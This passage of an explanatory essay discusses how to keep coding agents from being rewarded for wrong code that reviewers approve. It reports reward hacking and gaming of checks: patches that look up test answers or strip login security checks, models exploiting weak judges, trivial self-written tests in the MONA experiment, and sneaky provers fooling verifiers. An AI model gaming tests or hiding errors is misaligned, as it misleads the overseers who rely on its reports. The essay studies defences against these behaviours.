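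The same researchers later showed how much such results depend on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), they analysed one set of merged code in 88 ways. Code from agents that work under closer supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of these analyses than chance would produce. When they compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three did once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. They also found that Xia and Miller's result about extra bug fixes depends on how one classifies the purpose of a change. A company that built survival into a reward would have to make the same choices, which could change the behaviour it rewarded.

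Lack of attention before the merge is also part of the problem. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites a study in which the median pull request received no line-level comments, whether an agent or a person had written it, and an older study that linked low review coverage to more defects after release. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more later changes, relative to human code, in projects that merged more work without review, with about 6% more for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of unreviewed merges. People in those projects did eventually return to the code, but projects with little review may differ in many other ways.

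Better monitoring of running software could make later consequences more useful for training. In September 2026 Cursor released a bot called Rollouts. According to Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile*, it follows a change from the pull request into production, flags anything that gets worse and acts to restore normal operation. Cursor presents it as a product for developers, not as a source of rewards. A record of this kind would link a crash or slowdown to a particular change within hours or days, which would solve much of the problem of tracing faults that disrupt a running system. It would not reveal a security hole that nobody has attacked, or a duplicated function that nobody has had to change.

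## Changing the reward so that wrong code gains less

Reverts and complaints reveal only some mistakes, often late, so a company may have to change what it rewards at the time of review. In the approval formula, wrong code contributes (1 − p)f to the approval rate, where p is the share of changes that are correct and f is the false approval rate. The company can lower f, reward each false approval less, or raise p so that fewer wrong changes come up for review.

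### Hidden tests before review

One way to lower f is to require each patch to pass two checks that miss different errors. The company first runs tests that the agent has never seen, then sends the patches that pass to a reviewer. A patch that returns the right answer only for the tested inputs passes the tests but looks absurd to a reviewer reading the diff. Conversely, a tidy string function that splits flag emoji may get past a reviewer but fails a test that contains a flag.

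Suppose the tests accept 20% of wrong patches and the reviewer approves 30% of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 6% of wrong patches would get past both. But the errors in patches that pass the tests are probably subtler than average. If the reviewer approves 70% of those patches, 14% of wrong patches get past both, which is still less than half the 30% that the reviewer alone would approve.

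This depends on how good the tests are. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often wrong patches pass the tests used in training. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan asked a Claude model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The model saw the issue, the tests and, in most runs, the first 30 lines of the project's own fix. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the project's fix and called a task "hackable" if any passing patch behaved differently from the fix.

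| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A valid patch can differ from the reference fix, so the last column is the safer measure. An earlier version of the audit put the first figure at 28.6%, but three of the tasks it counted had passed only with the correct fix.

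Rajan told these models to cheat, so the rates show what the tests allow rather than what agents usually do. Data from ordinary training gives lower figures. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, trained it on 5,016 recorded sessions, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference fix. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, with estimates from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined two models' reviews. One patch detected the tests' random seeds and looked up the answers in a built-in table. Another removed security checks from a login system. The shares of wrong fixes in two other public training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%, and no person checked any of these verdicts.

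Hiding the tests helps on at least some tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the attacking model found a way to cheat on only 2 of 62 tasks, and only after it had read the grading code. Hiding the tests protects less in reinforcement learning, because the agent still learns which of its attempts passed. Over many tasks, it can learn what the tests tend to leave out.

A company can add tests for the gaps it finds, but it has to check the new tests too. Rajan used a model to write tests that would block the known wrong patches, and 61.9% of those tests also rejected the reference fix. A model judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. Results were much better when Rajan kept only tests that the reference fix passed and the wrong patch failed. With this rule, 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM-32B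 data now have a test that catches them.

### Giving reviewers a critic

A company can also lower f by having a model point out problems before anyone approves the change. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, OpenAI's first version of this, to write comments on code from ChatGPT.

Training a critic raises the same problem as training a coding agent. If people reward comments that seem good, the critic can learn to write convincing comments about bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew of at least one real bug, they could see which critiques had found it. McAleese and colleagues used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

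CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques tended to contain more of them. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The inserted bugs were harder to find than ChatGPT's natural ones, so the results may not carry over to the mistakes that an agent learns to make.

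OpenAI's later code reviewer can search the whole repository and run code, whereas CriticGPT received only a question and an answer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the later reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and its successor. In their tests, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with repository access and code execution than with the diff alone. Dedicated training improved it further. Repository access addresses a weakness of human review, since a model can use it to find the caller in another file that a new return value would break.

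OpenAI deliberately tuned the reviewer to miss more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making only if

P(correct) × (cost it saves) > (cost of checking it) + P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

A verifier used as a training reward can flag anything suspicious, because no developer has to read its false alarms during training. It can also use information about the task that a reviewer of a real pull request wouldn't have. Trębacz and colleagues therefore recommend separate verifiers for training and deployment. They warn that an agent that over-optimizes for its training reward may learn "overly cautious or stylised outputs", which would make later review harder. With separate verifiers, the agent also hasn't trained against the deployed reviewer.

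### What the reviewer's comments can show

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Those comments lead to code changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests. The researchers take the similar rates as a sign that the agent has not learned to evade the reviewer, though they say they have no clean way to measure this.

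The figures are encouraging about the comments, but they don't measure the false approval rate, because a bug that the reviewer misses produces no comment and appears in neither percentage. If the agent learned to hide half its bugs, the reviewer would comment less often, but authors might act on the remaining comments just as often as before.

A code change also doesn't prove that the comment was right. Agents often edit working code after mistaken complaints, as Bui's experiments showed, and code authors at OpenAI often use Codex to respond to the reviewer. People may also dismiss correct comments. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes spending an hour on a comment that had seemed wrong before finding that it was right. The seven-point difference could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms about agents' code, or that people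 care less about polishing code they didn't write.

More worryingly, when Trębacz and colleagues reduced how much the reviewer could think, it missed known problems in both kinds of code, but its performance fell faster on the agent's code. The test included only problems that people had already confirmed, so it left out any that both the reviewer and the people overlooked.

Trębacz also points out that the reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model. The reviewer therefore improves whenever the agent does, and the Qwen team argues that verification has to keep pace with the agent. But the two may share blind spots. If the agent overlooks that flag emoji consist of several units, the reviewer probably will too.

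### Training for solutions that are easy to check

An agent's reward can also include how easily someone else can check its work. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on grade-school mathematics problems. When they first rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its written solutions became so strange that people had trouble judging them. A reward for correctness can therefore raise p while making the remaining errors harder to catch.

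Their remedy builds on *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), which describes a game between a powerful but untrusted "prover" and a weaker "verifier". In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the prover is a large model and the verifier a much smaller one. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
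2. The prover receives problems with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
4. The next verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones that worked.

Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every helpful solution and no sneaky ones. In the experiments, the sneaky prover generally needed more training with each round to fool the verifier, while the helpful prover became more accurate.

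Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. The participants' accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions improved from round to round, and by the end these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the untrained model, which was correct much less often. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. These results are some of the best direct evidence that changing the reward can make human checking more reliable.

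The evidence about the sneaky solutions is weaker. People became worse at spotting the errors over the rounds, which suggests that tricks that work on a small model also work on people. But this was a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results.

The sneaky role seems to matter. In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, much as approval training would. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then retrained the verifier on its solutions. The prover generally needed longer to fool the verifier in later rounds, but the same pilot study found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions.

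Verifier size also mattered. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes, or because the training settings were poorly chosen. The first explanation, if right, is a reason to be careful about using one model as both the coding agent and its reviewer.

Training the prover to write checkable solutions made it considerably less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. They propose training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite its solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their own experiment, the solver answered 57.0% of problems correctly, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct. A single model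 trained in the original way answered only 22.3% correctly. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a related test in which a Claude model defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions over several rounds of discussion with a smaller model. The smaller model rejected about 94% of these defences, and 91% when the defender was told it was arguing with a weaker model. However, the defender was only following instructions, and a model trained to fool the smaller model might succeed much more often.

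Nobody appears to have run the full prover-verifier experiment on pull requests. In such an experiment, a sneaky agent would write faulty changes with reassuring descriptions, and a helpful agent would write correct changes that a weaker model could confirm. Kirchner and colleagues' method requires known answers for the training problems. Mathematics exercises have them, but for code a company would have to rely on tests, which have the gaps that Rajan found. A wrong patch that passed the tests would count as helpful, and the verifier would learn to accept it.

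### Modelling what the evaluator could not see

Lang and colleagues propose interpreting the evaluator's judgement differently, whereas the methods above try to improve it. Ordinary RLHF treats a judgement about a log file as if it were a judgement about everything that happened. Lang and colleagues' method instead gives the training algorithm the evaluator's beliefs, meaning the probability the evaluator would assign to each possible course of events after seeing each log. The algorithm then looks for true values that would explain the evaluator's choices, given those beliefs.

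Suppose a reviewer approves a string function whose description doesn't mention flag emoji. If the reviewer assumed that flags work, the approval is evidence that a function that handles flags is acceptable. If the reviewer assumed that flags probably break, the approval suggests that even a function with this fault is good enough to merge. Because the same approval can support different conclusions, the method requires information about what the reviewer believes.

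Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to recover the true values. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each is. If that average is 11 and the evaluator considers them equally likely, their values could be 11 and 11, or 2 and 20. An algorithm that assigns 20 to the outcome where the agent would have hidden an error will teach the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty "ambiguity". The NumPy example has no ambiguity, so the method can recover its true values up to a constant.

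Lang and colleagues tested the method with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four settings, while the corrected version learned the right behaviour in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because that setting still had ambiguity. In the fourth setting, the agent still hid its errors.

Real reviewers would be much harder to model because their beliefs differ and don't cover every detail of a project. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them. They also prove that small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the result if there is no ambiguity. That makes the proposal more plausible for narrow questions, such as whether a reviewer assumes the agent ran the full test suite.

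### Training models to admit failures

Lang and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators ask the agent about things they can't see. This helps only if the agent answers honestly, and an agent rewarded for approval has a reason not to mention a failed check.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the answer. After the model answers, the developer asks for a "confession", a report in which the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A second reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated.

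OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends partly on how often the model broke its instructions at all. If it did so in 22% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit one violation in five.

In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit this judge in its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more honest, and by the end they disclosed nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a story that satisfies a judge. The result is promising for coding agents because a reviewer who approves wrong code is also a weak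 judge. However, OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and longer training could teach a model to exploit the judge of its confessions too.

A model can confess only what it knows. A coding agent could disclose that flags break if its private check had shown this, but if it never thought of flags, even an honest confession would omit the problem. In most of the undisclosed violations in OpenAI's tests, the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake.

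Code reviewers would make better decisions if they could read the agent's confession before approving a change. But if their approval is the reward, an honest admission would lower that reward, which removes the protection that made the agent honest. During training, a company could collect confessions only after the reviewer has decided. It could show them to reviewers before the decision only when the work won't be used for training.

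### Random audits

A company can reduce the reward an agent gets from false approvals instead of preventing them. It can check a random sample of approved patches more thoroughly, for example by giving an expert unlimited time, and penalize the agent for any mistakes found.

Suppose an approved patch earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The company audits each approved patch with probability q, and an audit detects a wrong patch with probability d. If the audit catches the patch, the agent gets −L instead of 1. The agent's expected reward for a wrong patch that a reviewer has approved is then

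(1 − qd) × 1 + qd × (−L) = 1 − qd(1 + L).

This falls to zero when qd reaches 1 / (1 + L). If L is 4, audits have to catch 20% of false approvals. The less reliable the audits are, the more patches have to be audited.

| Penalty L | False approvals to catch (qd) | Patches to audit if d is 80% | Patches to audit if d is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 12.5% | 20% |

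At this threshold, an agent that can't solve a task gains nothing on average from getting a wrong patch approved. With more auditing, the agent does better if its patch is rejected or if it says that it failed.

Less auditing is enough when the agent can also write correct code. If reviewers approve a bug 95% of the time but correct patches only 90% of the time, training without audits would favour the bug. With a penalty of 4, audits that catch just over 1% of the bug's approved cases make its expected reward lower than that of correct code. The full 20% catch rate matters mainly on hard tasks where the agent has no correct attempts.

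For the rule to work, the agent must be unable to predict which patches the company will audit, and the penalty must reach the agent while it is still in training. The training algorithm must also use the full size of the penalty. Some algorithms clip or rescale rewards, which would weaken the effect.

The detection rate d must also hold for each kind of mistake. If auditors miss the same kinds of bugs as reviewers, d may be near zero for the very bugs that training favours, and auditing every patch won't help. Auditors should therefore use different methods from reviewers, such as new tests or unusual inputs, instead of reading the same diff for longer.

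The calculation also leaves out mistaken penalties. If audits wrongly fail a share e of correct patches, then at the threshold an approved correct patch loses e/d of its reward on average, whatever the size of L. With e at 5% and d at 50%, it loses 10%, which is tolerable. If e were nearly as high as d, the penalty would cancel almost all of the reward for correct code too.

Moderate penalties with frequent audits should work better than very large penalties with rare ones. In theory, a very large penalty requires few audits. With L at 99, catching 1% of false approvals is enough. But the agent would then be rewarded for 99 false approvals for each one penalized, and training could take a long time to average out such rare and extreme values.

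### Approval as a safeguard

So far, approval has been the weak part of the reward, and outcomes such as test results have corrected it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that approval can also protect against rewards based on outcomes. They are concerned with reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an early action looks harmless but sets up an undeserved reward later.

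Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only in ways that the overseer can recognize in advance as sensible.

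Farquhar and colleagues tested this on short Python problems with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem, and another model rated whether they were valid and correct. It then wrote a solution and earned reward for passing its own tests. The ratings did not depend on how much of the problem the tests covered, so a wrong solution could earn reward by passing tests that missed its errors.

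With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It could then pass them with code that didn't solve the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA was trained with the same ratings and test rewards, but its test-writing step got no reward for the code's success. It wrote better tests, and its solutions were correct more often, although its measured reward was lower. The pattern held across ten training runs for each method.

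The experiment was artificial. Farquhar and colleagues told the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve, and each task had only two steps. But the problem is realistic, because coding agents also write tests that help determine whether their work is accepted.

The main objection to this case for approval is that approval depends entirely on the approver's judgement, and Farquhar and colleagues largely accept this. MONA doesn't stop an agent from taking a single action that wrongly looks good, and the agent still has an incentive to make the approver believe that an action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that this kind of reward hacking can become more likely if the agent explains its action before the approver decides, for example in a pull-request description.

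How much MONA would help a coding agent therefore depends on what counts as a step. An approver has a fair chance of correctly judging a small edit or a single test, but if the step is a whole pull request, the agent can still write one that is convincing but faulty. Smaller steps require far more approvals, which a company could probably afford only by using a model as the approver.

MONA also conflicts with some of the other remedies. Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacking came back when approval depended on how a later step turned out, even though a separate, fixed model carried out that step. This suggests companies should be wary of rewarding code for surviving unchanged, since an agent could earn that reward by putting its code where nobody looks. A reviewer asked in advance would have no reason to approve of hiding code this way. But a reviewer also can't foresee a bug that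 shows up only in use, and ignoring outcomes would leave such bugs unpunished. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking. They expect it to become useful when agents' plans are too complicated for people to follow.

### More correct code

The remaining option is to raise p. Some of the strongest results come from formal verification, in which a program checks a mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes using such a verifier as the training reward, with an "integrity audit" that can override it. After training, the model solved 93.5% of new tasks on DafnyBench, a benchmark of verified programs, up from 66.1%, and 100% on another benchmark, SWE-Proof, up from 56.3%. It also improved on three problem sets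 it had not trained on.

Under the approval formula, an agent that went from 66.1% to 93.5% correct would gain about four fifths less from a given rise in f. A well-written description also has no effect on whether a proof is valid.

But the proof only shows that the code meets its specification. For the string function, someone would have to define a visible character precisely. If that definition left out flag emoji, a function that splits them could still pass. Most pull requests come with a short issue report instead of a formal specification. A model that wrote its own specification could make it too weak, just as the model in the MONA experiment wrote tests that were too easy. People would then have to review the specification, which is usually shorter than the code but not necessarily easier to judge.

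Developers can train the coder and the checker together when no formal specification exists. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) describes a single model that learns both to write and to verify programs by training on problems with known answers. The model's developers caution that a higher pass rate doesn't guarantee correct code, and advise verifying its programs independently.
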